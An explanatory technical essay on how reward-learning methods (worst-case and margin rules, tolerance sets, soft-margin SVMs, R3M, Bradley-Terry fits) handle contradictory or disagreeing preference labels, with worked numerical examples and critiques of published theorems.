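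Minimising the unclipped average can misrank options even when the labels don't contradict each other. Suppose judges prefer A to B twice, B to C once, and C to D twice. These labels all agree with the order A, B, C, D. Subtracting losses from wins gives 2 for A, −1 for B, 1 for C and −2 for D, so the optimal rewards are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The reward puts C above B, against the only label that compares them. That label has an error of 2, but the other four have errors of −2 each, which outweigh it in the average.

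Clipping removes the credit. The clipped average is

(1/N) Σ max(0, −θ·d_n),

which can't be negative. A zero reward always reaches the minimum of 0, whether or not the labels conflict. If they don't, rewards that satisfy every label are also optimal, but so are rewards that do so by a billionth. If they do conflict, the optimal rewards are those with no negative gap, which is exactly the set that the worst-case rule accepts.

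When 9 in 10 labels rank A above B, a reward gap of g in favour of A gives an average error of 0.1g, and the same gap in favour of B gives 0.9g. Both errors are zero at a tie and grow with g, so only a tie minimises the error, even though favouring B gives a larger error than favouring A.

### What a margin changes

A margin makes ties expensive. If the rule demands a gap of at least 1 on every label, it minimises

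(1/N) Σ max(0, 1 − θ·d_n).

Under the margin rule, a zero reward gives every label a loss of 1. For θ close to zero, every term is still positive, so the average loss is exactly 1 − θ·d̄, where d̄ is the mean difference vector. A small step in the direction of d̄ reduces this loss unless d̄ is zero, so a zero reward is optimal only if the difference vectors cancel. If they do, no small step reduces the loss, and because the loss is convex, the zero reward is a global minimum.

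With a 9 to 1 split, the average loss for a gap g between −1 and 1 is 0.9(1 − g) + 0.1(1 + g) = 1 − 0.8g, which falls until g reaches 1. Beyond that point, the nine majority labels add no loss and the loss from the contrary label keeps growing, so the best gap is 1. With a 6 to 4 split, the average loss over the same range is 1 − 0.2g, and the best gap is also 1. With a 5 to 5 split, every gap from −1 to 1 gives the same average loss.

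| Rule | Gap at 9 to 1 | Gap at 6 to 4 | Gap at 5 to 5 | When a zero reward is optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest error | 0 | 0 | 0 | When the labels conflict |
| Average error, clipped at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always |
| Average error, unclipped, rewards from −1 to 1 | 2 | 2 | Undetermined, −2 to 2 | When the difference vectors sum to zero |
| Average clipped error with a margin of 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined, −1 to 1 | When the difference vectors sum to zero |

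Maximum likelihood gives gaps of 2.20, 0.41 and 0 for the same 90–10, 60–40 and 50–50 splits. By contrast, none of the four rules distinguishes a strong majority from a weak one. The size of the gap depends on the developer's chosen margin under the margin rule, and on the box under the unclipped average. In a policy trained with a KL penalty of weight β, a gap of 1 therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(1/β), whether nine judges in ten preferred A or six in ten.

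Adding the same margin to every label does not change which rewards are optimal under the worst-case rule. A margin of 1, for example, raises every error by 1, so the largest error also rises by 1 under every reward. Margins that differ between labels can help. Kim and colleagues propose such margins for judges who report the strength of a preference as a number y between −1 and 1. Their method requires a gap of at least c|y| in the direction the judge stated, where c is a scaling constant.

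Suppose c = 1, and one label records a preference for A with strength 0.9 while another records a preference for B with strength 0.1. If A's reward exceeds B's by g, the errors are 0.9 − g and 0.1 + g. The larger error is smallest when g = 0.4, so A gets the higher reward. Two opposing labels of equal strength would still give A and B the same reward. More generally, a zero reward remains optimal exactly when the labels with the largest margin conflict with one another.

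A margin can also serve as a strict constraint, which excludes ties. But if labels contradict each other, no reward satisfies the constraints, as with a negative tolerance in Kim and colleagues' method. Nasipuri and colleagues impose a strict margin η because a zero reward satisfies every weak inequality and so agrees with every ranking. To prevent contradictory constraints, they keep only the majority's choice on each pair. If the majority choices form a cycle, they also drop enough comparisons to break it, but they never drop one on which the judges were unanimous.

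### The same rules on a cycle

If there is one label each for A over B, B over C and C over A, the difference vectors sum to zero. The worst-case rule and the clipped average both require three non-negative gaps that sum to zero, so all three items tie. The unclipped average is zero for every reward in the box, so it rules none of them out. Under the margin rule, any reward whose three gaps are all at most 1 is optimal, including a zero reward. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 meet the margin exactly on two labels and miss it by 3 on the third, which gives the same average error of 1 as a tie. A developer could therefore get a strict ranking of the three items that the labels don't support.

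If a second judge also prefers A to B, the difference vectors no longer cancel. The worst-case rule and the clipped average still return a three-way tie. The unclipped average sets A to 1 and B to −1 but leaves C undetermined. The margin rule places A 1 above B, but C can lie anywhere from 1 below B to 1 above A. Maximum likelihood places C halfway between A and B.

### Null solutions in linear classifiers

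Researchers who used linear programming to classify data had run into the same problem by the 1980s. They wanted to separate two groups of points with a plane w·x = γ, where w is a vector and γ is a threshold. Setting both to zero puts every point on the boundary, where a weak inequality counts none of them as an error. Fitting a linear reward is the special case in which the points are difference vectors, the threshold is zero, and every point should fall on the positive side.

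One early program maximised the smallest distance by which any point fell on its correct side, which amounts to minimising the largest error. *Evaluating the maximize minimum distance formulation of the linear discriminant problem* (1989) reports that this program occasionally produced a function that was zero everywhere, which assigned every observation to a single category. The paper attributes the failure to one aspect of the formulation and offers a simple revision, which guarantees an acceptable answer when a single function can classify all the training data correctly. This corresponds to preferences that don't conflict, for which Gordan's theorem already ensures that some reward does better than zero.

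Other programs had the same difficulty. In *A Unified Mathematical Programming Formulation for the Discriminant Problem*, Stam and Ragsdale complained that many such methods produced unbounded or otherwise unacceptable solutions, and that solutions changed when the data were linearly transformed.

Bennett and Mangasarian (1991), in *Robust Linear Programming Discrimination of Two Linearly Inseparable Sets*, used a margin to solve the problem for overlapping groups. Their program measures how far each point falls short of lying at least 1 beyond the plane on its correct side, and minimises the sum of the two groups' average shortfalls. As with preferences, w = 0 is optimal only under an exact cancellation, which here means that both groups have the same average position. Averaging each group separately matters because the threshold is free. If the program summed the shortfalls over all points,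 a large group could outweigh a small one, and assigning every point to the large group could become optimal.

The other way to rule out a zero solution is normalisation. Mangasarian returned to the problem in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997), minimising the total distance from misclassified points to the plane with the norm of w fixed at 1. Audet, Hansen and colleagues use the same restriction in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation* (2004) and note that it excludes the null solution. If labels split 9 to 1 in favour of A over B and the size of the reward gap is fixed at 1, the clipped average is 0.1 when the reward favours A and 0.9 when it favours B, so minimising it selects a reward that favours A.

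Restricting the vectors to norm 1 makes the optimisation harder because the problem is no longer convex: the average of two such vectors usually has a norm below 1. For one measure of distance, Audet and colleagues note that solving 2n linear programs is enough for n features. For ordinary Euclidean distance, their exact method took an average of 5 seconds on 2,000 points with 4 features, and almost 11 hours with 11 features. A poorly chosen normalisation can also change the answer. *A ratio model for discriminant analysis using linear programming* (1996) describes one that distorted solutions and did not always find the best solution, so researchers replaced it.

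For preference data, normalisation excludes a zero reward but not every degenerate one. A reward of 1 for every item has a largest entry of 1 and gives no errors, so a developer must also fix the average reward at zero. Even then, A and B can still tie. If judges split 9 to 1 between A and B and always prefer both to C, then rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 average zero, have a largest absolute value of 1, and give a clipped error of zero. The margin rule separates A from B in this example because a tie between them now adds to the error.

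### Zero rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour instead of from comparisons. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described degeneracy as a key issue for the field. By degeneracy they meant that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, which always includes the zero reward.

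Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate Ng and Russell's method. For a known policy, the constraints require that in every state the expert's action leads to at least as much expected future reward as any other action. These are linear inequalities in the reward, and any constant reward, including zero, satisfies them. To choose among the rewards that satisfy them, the method maximises the difference in value between the expert's action and the next best one, summed over all states, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. This favours large differences and rewards that are zero in most states. A bound on each reward keeps the differences from growing without limit.

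The penalty can make the zero reward optimal again. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker derive a threshold for λ above which this happens, and recommend searching for a value just below it to find the simplest useful reward. The same happens with the margin rule for preferences. If the rewards of two items can vary independently, and λ times the sum of their absolute values is added to the average loss, zero becomes optimal at λ = 0.2 when the labels split 6 to 4 and at λ = 0.8 when they split 9 to 1.

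The method works well when the expert is consistent. In a 16 by 16 grid world, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker recovered a reward whose optimal policy matched the expert's action in 94% of the states. They warn that the method is likely to return zero when an expert pursues a series of goals that require different actions in the same state, as an animal might in a behavioural experiment. The constraints then act like contradictory labels under the clipped average. They force ties wherever the expert's actions conflict, which leaves no separation to maximise.

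To fix this, they split the record at the points where the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each part. They illustrate the method with a snake on a 48 by 48 grid that chases one reward at a time, and they supply the times when the reward moves. With real data, an analyst would have to estimate those times first.

Kim and colleagues use a different form of separation for demonstrations. A zero reward is always feasible in their method, so they choose the feasible reward that gives the expert the largest advantage over a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts at random. For contradictory preference labels, they rely on their tolerance ε_r instead of minimising the error.

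### The zero cost vector in inverse optimisation

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is a special case of inverse optimisation, which looks for an objective that would make an observed decision optimal. Kim and colleagues make this explicit by writing the expert's problem as a linear program. The decision is how often the expert takes each action in each state, and the reward supplies the coefficients of the objective.

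A cost vector of zero makes every permitted decision optimal, so it always solves the inverse problem. Analysts can exclude it by fixing the norm of the cost vector, or by requiring the costs to sum to 1 when they know that costs cannot be negative. They can also start from a rough estimate of the costs and look for the smallest change that makes the observed decision optimal, but this approach may still return zero if the estimate is poor.

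Noise in a recorded decision has a similar effect to a contrary label. Suppose a factory splits its output between two products, and a measurement error makes the recorded plan fall strictly inside the region of permitted plans. Under any non-zero cost vector, some small change to the plan would lower the cost, so only the zero vector makes the recorded plan exactly optimal. Fixing the norm of the cost vector at 1 rules out zero and leaves no exact solution, so the analyst has to look for costs under which the plan is close to optimal.

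## Allowing slack for contradictory labels

When a fitting rule minimizes error, a single contrary label can force a tie. Several methods avoid this by letting the reward contradict some of the labels. Some use one allowance for the whole dataset, so a 9 to 1 majority has the same effect as a 1 to 9 minority. Others give each label its own allowance, so the result depends on how many labels are on each side.

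### One tolerance for every label

Kim and colleagues replace the search for the smallest error with a limit on it. They keep every reward whose preference error is at most ε_r on every label:

R(ε_r) = { r with values from −1 to 1 : −r·d_n ≤ ε_r for every label n }.

Every reward gap must therefore be at least −ε_r. A positive ε_r gives every label the same slack, and a negative ε_r imposes a margin.

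Let g = r(A) − r(B) be the reward gap in the ten comparisons of A and B. A label for A requires g ≥ −ε_r, and a label for B requires g ≤ ε_r. Suppose both labels occur. If ε_r is negative, no g meets both conditions, so the set is empty. If ε_r is zero, only a tie meets both. If ε_r is positive, g can be anywhere from −ε_r to ε_r, which allows a tie or a small gap in favour of either response.

With ε_r = 0.1, the band runs from −0.1 to 0.1 whether the labels split 9 to 1, 5 to 5 or 1 to 9. Every label for A imposes the same constraint, so the counts don't affect the set.

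Gaps can be slightly larger in longer conflicts. If the weights μ_n sum to 1 and the weighted difference vectors sum to zero, the weighted gaps also sum to zero, and the gap on label n is at most ε_r(1 − μ_n)/μ_n. This bound is ε_r for a pair labelled both ways and 2ε_r for a cycle of three items.

A positive tolerance always admits the zero reward. It also admits any other reward, even one that contradicts every label, if that reward is scaled down enough, because multiplying a reward by 0.01 divides all its errors by 100. A policy that only maximises reward behaves identically under r and 0.01r, so a set with positive tolerance does not rule out any policy that is optimal for some reward. The resulting policy therefore depends entirely on how the developer chooses a reward from the set.

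Keeping the true reward in the set without shrinking it can require a large tolerance. Suppose the true rewards are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and one of ten judges prefers B by mistake. That label has a preference error of 1, so the true reward stays in the set only if ε_r is at least 1. At that tolerance, the set also contains rewards that reverse other pairs by as much as 1, including pairs on which all ten judges agreed.

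Kim and colleagues suggest setting ε_r using any knowledge of how the judges choose. Without such knowledge, they advise starting with a large ε_r and lowering it until the set becomes trivial or empty. If the labels conflict, the set at ε_r = 0 contains exactly the rewards that the worst-case rule accepts, with all their ties, and any lower value makes the set empty. The developer therefore has to stop lowering ε_r before it reaches zero, but cannot tell from the labels where to stop. In their preference-only simulation, Kim and colleagues could use ε_r = −0.01 because the simulated judge never erred.

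Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give similar advice for learning from demonstrations, but add a check on validation performance as the tolerances tighten. For preference labels, the equivalent check would count how many held-out comparisons the chosen reward ranks correctly. That at least gives a reason to stop at one positive value rather than another.

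### Choosing one reward from the set

A linear program with only these constraints can return any member of the set, including a degenerate one. Kim and colleagues' 2024 method therefore maximises the difference in return between an expert and a deliberately poor policy.

Suppose an expert picks A 90% of the time and the poor policy picks at random. The difference in expected reward is (0.9 − 0.5)r(A) + (0.1 − 0.5)r(B) = 0.4g, where g = r(A) − r(B), and it is largest when g equals the tolerance ε_r. The chosen reward correctly favours A. But because the demonstrations determine only the direction of the gap and the tolerance determines its size, the gap would be the same if the expert picked A 51% of the time, or if the preference labels split 1 to 9 against A.

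The second objective makes better use of the rest of the data. If judges always prefer A and B to a third response C, and the expert never picks C, the best rewards at ε_r = 0.1 are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and −1 for C. Even at ε_r = 0 they are 1, 1 and −1, so the policy learns to avoid C. The objective doesn't help if disputed pairs link all the items and ε_r is zero, because the set then contains only constant rewards.

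A developer without demonstrations could use the preferred items in place of the expert's behaviour and the rejected items in place of the poor policy's. This amounts to minimising the unclipped average error within the tolerance set. Any majority for A then gives g = ε_r, and any majority for B gives g = −ε_r, so g depends on which item the majority prefers but still not on the size of the majority.

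A strict gap between demonstrators rules out ties. The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues analyses constraints requiring that demonstrator i outperform demonstrator j by at least some amount. These amounts add up along a chain. If the first demonstrator must beat the second by 0.1 and the second must beat the third by 0.2, every accepted reward gives the best and worst policies returns that differ by at least 0.3, which excludes flat rewards. However, this guarantee holds only if some reward satisfies every constraint, and none does when the strict gaps form a cycle.

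Graded feedback can exclude a tie even when judges disagree. In the earlier example of strength-based margins from Kim and colleagues, with strengths of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B and c = 1, a tolerance of ε_r allows gaps from 0.9 − ε_r to ε_r − 0.1. No gap is accepted when ε_r is below 0.5, and a tie is accepted only when ε_r is at least 0.9.

The strongest label on each side still determines the set, no matter how many weaker labels there are. If nine judges prefer A with strength 0.3 and one prefers B with strength 0.9, the smallest workable tolerance is 0.6, and the only accepted gap is then 0.3 in favour of B, even though nine of the ten judges prefer A.

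In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from such a set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the output with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards in the set. If the output has to be a reward, this is the set's Chebyshev centre, the point whose greatest distance from any member is smallest.

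Their approach protects against a bad arbitrary choice, but it does not recover a majority that the constraints have already discarded. The band from −ε_r to ε_r is symmetric, so its centre is a tie. The policy that minimises the worst-case loss would therefore choose A and B equally often, even after a 9 to 1 split.

### A tolerance for each demonstrator

The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues gives each demonstrator a separate tolerance, which limits how far that demonstrator's return can fall below the best possible. A reward must satisfy all the limits. When two demonstrators disagree, the accepted rewards can fit the more trusted one more closely.

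For example, suppose one demonstrator picks action a1 90% of the time and has a tolerance of 0.1, while nine poor demonstrators always pick a2 and have a tolerance of 1. With rewards scaled to be non-negative and sum to 1, as in the paper, the accepted differences r(a1) − r(a2) run from −0.11 to 1. Adding a thousand more poor demonstrators would not change this range. The paper proves that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard likelihood-based method, favours a2 once there are enough poor demonstrators, so ignoring the number of poor demonstrators is an advantage here.

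Choosing a single reward can undo this advantage. The paper selects the reward that gives the average demonstrator the largest lead over a baseline policy. In the example, the average demonstrator picks a1 only 9% of the time, while a random baseline picks it 50% of the time. The rule therefore selects the reward difference −0.11, and a policy trained on that reward always chooses a2. This example violates the paper's assumption that the baseline is much worse than the demonstrators, since the random policy is better than their average.

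Where the assumption holds, the method can work well. In the paper's test, five simulated demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools. Averaged over the runs, the fitted model scored a correct answer above a near-correct one 70% of the time. The likelihood-based model did so 32% of the time, below the 50% that a constant reward would get.

All of this depends on the stated limits being true. If a developer wrongly declares a demonstrator nearly optimal, the constraints can exclude the true reward. Setting a separate tolerance for each preference judge would carry the same risk.

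### Does the tolerance set generalise to new labels?

Kim and colleagues support the tolerance set with a guarantee, their Theorem 4.1. Suppose r belongs to R(ε_r), and a new pair and its label come from the same distribution as the N labels in the data. Then, for any δ between 0 and 1, the theorem states that

P(error on the new label ≥ ε_r) ≤ √(log(1/δ) / (2N))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.9%.

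The proof assigns 1 to each label whose error reaches ε_r and 0 to every other label. Because r belongs to the set, the average over the data should be zero. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of N independent observations can fall below its expected value, which gives the bound.

The theorem has a small mistake at the boundary, where it counts an error equal to ε_r as a violation even though the set allows it. With ε_r = 0, the zero reward belongs to the set and has an error of exactly 0 on every new label, so the probability on the left is 1. Replacing "≥" with ">" fixes this. The corrected statement holds trivially for the zero reward, because its error never exceeds a non-negative tolerance, so a good bound is not evidence that a reward is useful.

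The more serious problem is that Hoeffding's inequality applies to a reward fixed before the labels are collected, whereas the method chooses r to fit those labels. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts from a billion, each with two responses, and judges toss a coin for every label. If the reward for each response can be set independently, the developer can give 1 to every chosen response and −1 to every rejected one, and assign 1 and −1 arbitrarily on all the other prompts. With ε_r = 0.1, this reward has no violations in the data unless a prompt recurs with the opposite label. On new labels, it has an error of 2 about half the time, even though the bound on the violation rate is 3.9%.

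A valid guarantee has to depend on how many rewards the method can adjust. Campi and Garatti proved such a guarantee in 2008 for convex programs whose constraints are drawn at random. If a program with p unknowns and N random constraints always has a unique solution, the chance that this solution violates a new constraint with probability above q is at most the chance of getting fewer than p heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q. Adding an adjustable tolerance of zero or more guarantees a solution, and a tie-breaking rule can make it unique.

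Kim and colleagues simulate a task with ten states and two actions, which has 20 unknown rewards. For 20 unknowns and 1,000 labels, the Campi–Garatti bound at 95% confidence is about 2.8%. This is tighter than the 3.9% in Theorem 4.1 because Hoeffding's inequality is loose when there are no violations. With 500 unknowns, the bound rises to about 53%, which is no better than random guessing. The guarantee can therefore be repaired for small problems, but it does not extend to reward models with as many free parameters as labels.

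### Linear programs that allow no slack

Some recent methods keep the constraints but drop the slack. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) cites the 2024 linear program and uses a version for noiseless labels. This version searches for feature weights between −1 and 1 that give a strictly positive gap on every preference, with a threshold of 0.0001, and an exact tie wherever the labeller calls two items equal. It would have no solution if one pair had two opposite labels.

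Such contradictions are rare because the method normally queries pairs that the remaining weights rank differently. Either answer is then consistent with some of those weights, except where the gap between the two items is smaller than the threshold. The method queries a pair whose answer the earlier labels already imply only when it finds no contested pair.

A wrong answer removes the true weights from the set of candidate weights, and the error goes unnoticed because all later questions concern the weights that remain. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) has the same weakness because it uses preference queries to shrink a region of weights until only those consistent with every answer remain.

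Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend the assumption that labels from a language model are noiseless, and they take a majority vote of three queries for each pair. If each query were independently wrong 10% of the time, the vote would be wrong 2.8% of the time. But repeated queries to one model can make the same mistake, and voting then helps less.

### A separate slack for each comparison

Soft margins allow violations but charge for them. An early use in reward learning is maximum margin planning, which Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2006 for learning from an expert. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it, the method finds feature weights w that minimise

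‖w‖² + Cξ,

where the expert's return must exceed that of each alternative policy by a margin, minus the slack ξ. The margin is larger for policies that differ more from the expert's. C sets the price of slack, and the term ‖w‖² keeps the weights small.

The textbook recommends the method for imperfect experts because an earlier approach, apprenticeship learning, may return w = 0 for them. The slack alone does not prevent this. In the formula above, all the alternatives share one ξ, which must be large enough to cover the worst violation, as in the worst-case rule. If preference labels conflict and all have a margin of 1, ξ is at least 1 under every reward. The zero reward reaches that minimum and has no weight penalty, so it is the unique optimum.

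Separate slack variables change the result. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a version of maximum margin planning with one for each demonstration, as in support vector machines, a standard method of classification. Applied to preference labels, the idea gives a ranking support vector machine, which minimises

‖θ‖² + C Σ ξ_n, subject to θ·d_n ≥ 1 − ξ_n and ξ_n ≥ 0 for every label n.

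The smallest slack that satisfies a label's constraint is max(0, 1 − θ·d_n), so allowing slack gives the margin rule with a penalty on the size of the reward. A contrary label now adds only its own violation to the objective, so nine labels for A outweigh one for B.

The effect of the penalty is easy to calculate for a single pair. If each response has its own reward, the smallest weights that give a gap g are g/2 and −g/2, at a cost of g²/2. When k labels favour A and m favour B, with k at least m, the best gap is

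g = min(1, C(k − m)).

At C = 0.1, this gives a gap of 0.8 for a 9 to 1 split, 0.2 for 6 to 4, and 0 for 5 to 5. The penalty therefore fixes two defects of the plain margin rule, which gives a gap of 1 for both of the first two splits and leaves the third undetermined.

But the formula depends on the lead in votes, not the share. Splits of 90 to 10 and 60 to 40 have leads of 80 and 20, so both give a gap of 1 at C = 0.1. To keep distinguishing large majorities from small ones as the dataset grows, the developer has to lower C in proportion.

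Nasipuri and colleagues assign slack to each candidate response instead of each comparison, and minimise the total slack with a linear program.

### A separate shift for each label

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) adds slack to the Bradley-Terry model. Its method, R3M, adds a shift δ_i to the reward gap g_i of label i, so the fitted probability of the observed choice becomes σ(g_i + δ_i). A large shift makes a contrary label probable without changing the reward. An ℓ1 penalty, λ|δ_i|, keeps R3M from explaining every label this way and tends to leave most shifts at exactly zero.

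The same device appeared earlier in classification. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters (Long Version)* (2013) gives each data point its own penalised shift, following work by She and Owen. It contrasts this approach with models that apply the same flip probabilities to the whole dataset and can't single out individual examples.

The best shift has a simple formula. For a fixed reward, the loss from label i is

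−log σ(g_i + δ_i) + λ|δ_i|.

A negative shift would raise both terms, so only positive ones matter. Increasing δ_i reduces the first term at the rate 1 − σ(g_i + δ_i) and increases the second at the rate λ. The two rates balance when the fitted probability of the label is 1 − λ, which gives

δ_i = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − g_i).

With λ = 0.2, the threshold log(1/λ − 1) is log 4, or 1.39. Labels with a gap below this get just enough shift to bring their fitted probability up to 80%, and the rest get none.

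Under maximum likelihood, label i has weight 1 − σ(g_i) in the gradient. R3M reduces this weight to λ for every shifted label, so each label's weight is the smaller of 1 − σ(g_i) and λ. This limits how much any one label can influence the reward.

For k labels in favour of A and m in favour of B, suppose the cap applies to the minority only. The two sides balance when k(1 − σ(g)) = λm, so the fitted gap is

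g = log(k/(λm) − 1).

At λ = 0.2, a 9 to 1 split gives a gap of log 44 = 3.78, and a 6 to 4 split gives a gap of log 6.5 = 1.87. The table compares these gaps with those from the other methods.

| Split (A to B) | Shared tolerance, ε_r = 0.1 | Soft margin, C = 0.1 | R3M, λ = 0.2 | Maximum likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 0 | −0.1 to 2 | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 9 to 1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.78 | 2.20 |
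| 6 to 4 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.87 | 0.41 |
| 5 to 5 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 | Undetermined, −1.39 to 1.39 | 0 |

R3M treats the minority as mistaken and moves the reward gap towards the one that unanimous labels would produce. This is reasonable when judges split 9 to 1. When they split 6 to 4, the fitted reward predicts that judges will choose A 87% of the time, although only 60% did. If the four dissenters really preferred the other response, R3M has made the reward overconfident.

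The estimate becomes unstable near an even split. Labels that split 51 to 49 give a gap of 1.44 in favour of A, and labels that split 49 to 51 give the same gap in favour of B, so changing two votes in a hundred lowers the predicted probability that A is preferred from 81% to 19%. This jump occurs whenever λ is below one half, because the cap then applies to both sides near a tie and only the larger count matters. If λ is at least one half, the gap passes smoothly through zero.

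### How far shifts undo random flips

If each label has a 10% chance of being reversed, maximum likelihood shrinks large gaps more than small ones. R3M raises all the gaps, but by different amounts. The table assumes unlimited labels on a single pair.

| True gap | Maximum likelihood | R3M, λ = 0.5 | R3M, λ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.21 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.98 | 2.98 |
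| 4 | 2.05 | 2.67 | 3.63 |
| Infinite | 2.20 | 2.83 | 3.78 |

At λ = 0.5, R3M almost recovers a gap of 2, but overstates the smaller gaps and understates a gap of 4. At λ = 0.2, its estimate of the 0.5 gap is nearly four times the true value. No single λ recovers every gap, because R3M can't distinguish ordinary disagreement on a close pair from a labeling mistake on an easy one. A developer who knows the flip rate can recover all of these gaps by including that rate in the likelihood. R3M, however, is suited to data in which a few labels are badly wrong and nobody knows which ones.

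The method adds little computation in a neural network. For each batch of labels, it calculates the shifts from the formula and updates the reward with an ordinary gradient step. At the start of training, when all gaps are close to zero, any λ below one half gives every label a positive shift and the same weight. The first steps therefore follow the average difference vector, and labels lose their shifts as the reward begins to agree with them.

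The cap slows memorisation but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a flipped label contradicts a reward gap of 3. Its weight is 0.95 under maximum likelihood and 0.2 under R3M with λ = 0.2, so training pushes the network less strongly to fit it. But if the network has enough capacity to satisfy every label, training can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by increasing all the gaps, with no shifts at all. R3M finds outliers only while fitting them would conflict with other labels, or before training has gone far enough to memorise them.

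Bukharin and colleagues also applied the method to two datasets of human preferences over language-model responses. They report non-zero shifts for 1.2% of the labels in a dialogue dataset and 10.8% in a summarisation dataset, and infer that both contain noisy preferences. The choices of a language-model judge matched the shifted labels less often than the others, which supports the view that the shifted labels are lower quality. These percentages are not flip rates, because a label gets a shift whenever its fitted gap is below the threshold. The share therefore depends on λ, the model's capacity and the number of close comparisons in the dataset.

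### The recovery theorem for R3M

Bukharin and colleagues argue that R3M can learn the true reward and identify outliers when few labels are corrupt. Their Theorem 4.4 assumes that at most s of the n labels have a non-zero true shift, that the true shifts are bounded, and that the rewards sum to zero and have a bounded sum of squares. With m rewards to estimate, it states that, with high probability,

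average squared error in the reward gaps + average squared error in the shifts ≤ (4/γ²)(4s/n + C₀m/n).

Here C₀ is a constant, and γ depends on the bounds and is at most 1/4. If s is no larger than m, the error shrinks at the same rate as with clean labels.

The theorem sets λ = 1/n, and at that value R3M is ordinary maximum likelihood. In the theorem's objective, the losses are averaged over the n labels, but the penalty is the full sum λΣ|δ_i|. Raising one shift from zero reduces the average loss at a rate of (1 − σ(g_i))/n, which is always less than the 1/n rate at which the penalty grows. Every shift therefore stays at zero, regardless of the reward or how wrong the label is.

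This λ is on a different scale from the one in the update for a single label. A penalty of 1/n in the averaged objective corresponds to λ = 1 per label, which caps a label's weight at 1 and has no effect. The value of 0.2 in the examples corresponds to a penalty of 0.2/n. Bukharin and colleagues found non-zero shifts in their experiments, so they must have used a smaller penalty than the one in the theorem.

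The proof arrives at this value because it requires λ to be at least the steepest reduction in loss that any shift could bring. A lemma shows that this reduction never exceeds 1/n, so the proof takes λ = 1/n, which meets the requirement by setting every shift to zero.

The bound on the rewards may still be correct, since a small number of labels, each with a weight of at most 1, can change a bounded estimate by only a limited amount. It would then show how robust maximum likelihood is to rare corruption, and it gives no reason to prefer R3M. The part about outliers is trivial, because when all the estimated shifts are zero, their average squared error is the average squared true shift, which is small because few labels are corrupt.

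The theorem gives no useful guarantee when labels flip at a constant rate, even if it is read as a statement about maximum likelihood. If 10% of labels are corrupt, 4s/n is 0.4 regardless of dataset size. Because 4/γ² is at least 64, the bound on the average squared error is at least 25.6, which allows a typical error of about 5 in each reward gap.

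## When the contradictions come from groups that disagree

Slack makes sense for labels that are wrong. But if a minority of judges sincerely prefers the other response, their labels aren't mistakes, and collecting more labels doesn't remove the conflict. A single reward then has to be a compromise between the groups, and the fitting rule determines which compromise.

### Hidden context and Borda count

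*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a judge's choice but is not an input to the reward. The obvious example is the judge's identity, but the labelling instructions, the date, and passing noise in how the judge values a response also count.

They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit combines these hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks items by their average share of wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward that can be set independently for each item. The result holds because the fit matches each item's expected number of wins to its observed number. An item with a higher reward is more likely to beat any given rival, so it has more expected wins and therefore more observed wins.

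Suppose 55% of judges rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. Each judge is consistent. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C unanimously. Each response's win shares against its two rivals add up to 1.10 for A, 1.45 for B and 0.45 for C. B therefore gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. With C's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B.

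| Pair | Share of labels | Fitted probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Whether B is a good compromise depends on how much each group cares, which the labels don't record. If the larger group values A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 1 and 0.5, the averages are 1.65, 1.00 and 0.23. These averages rank every pair the way the majority does, but the fit still puts B first. If the larger group values B at 2.9 instead of 1, B has the highest average, but the labels stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone.

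The motivating example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, but a minority depends on that information. An assistant trained on the labels learns to leave it out, even though mentioning it has higher value on average.

Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, the totals become 1.10 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C, so A comes first.

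### Sampling and near-duplicates

Disagreement between groups makes the fit depend on which pairs judges compare, just as random flips do, even when no labels are flipped. In the example, the fit ranks A above B once judges compare them more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs.

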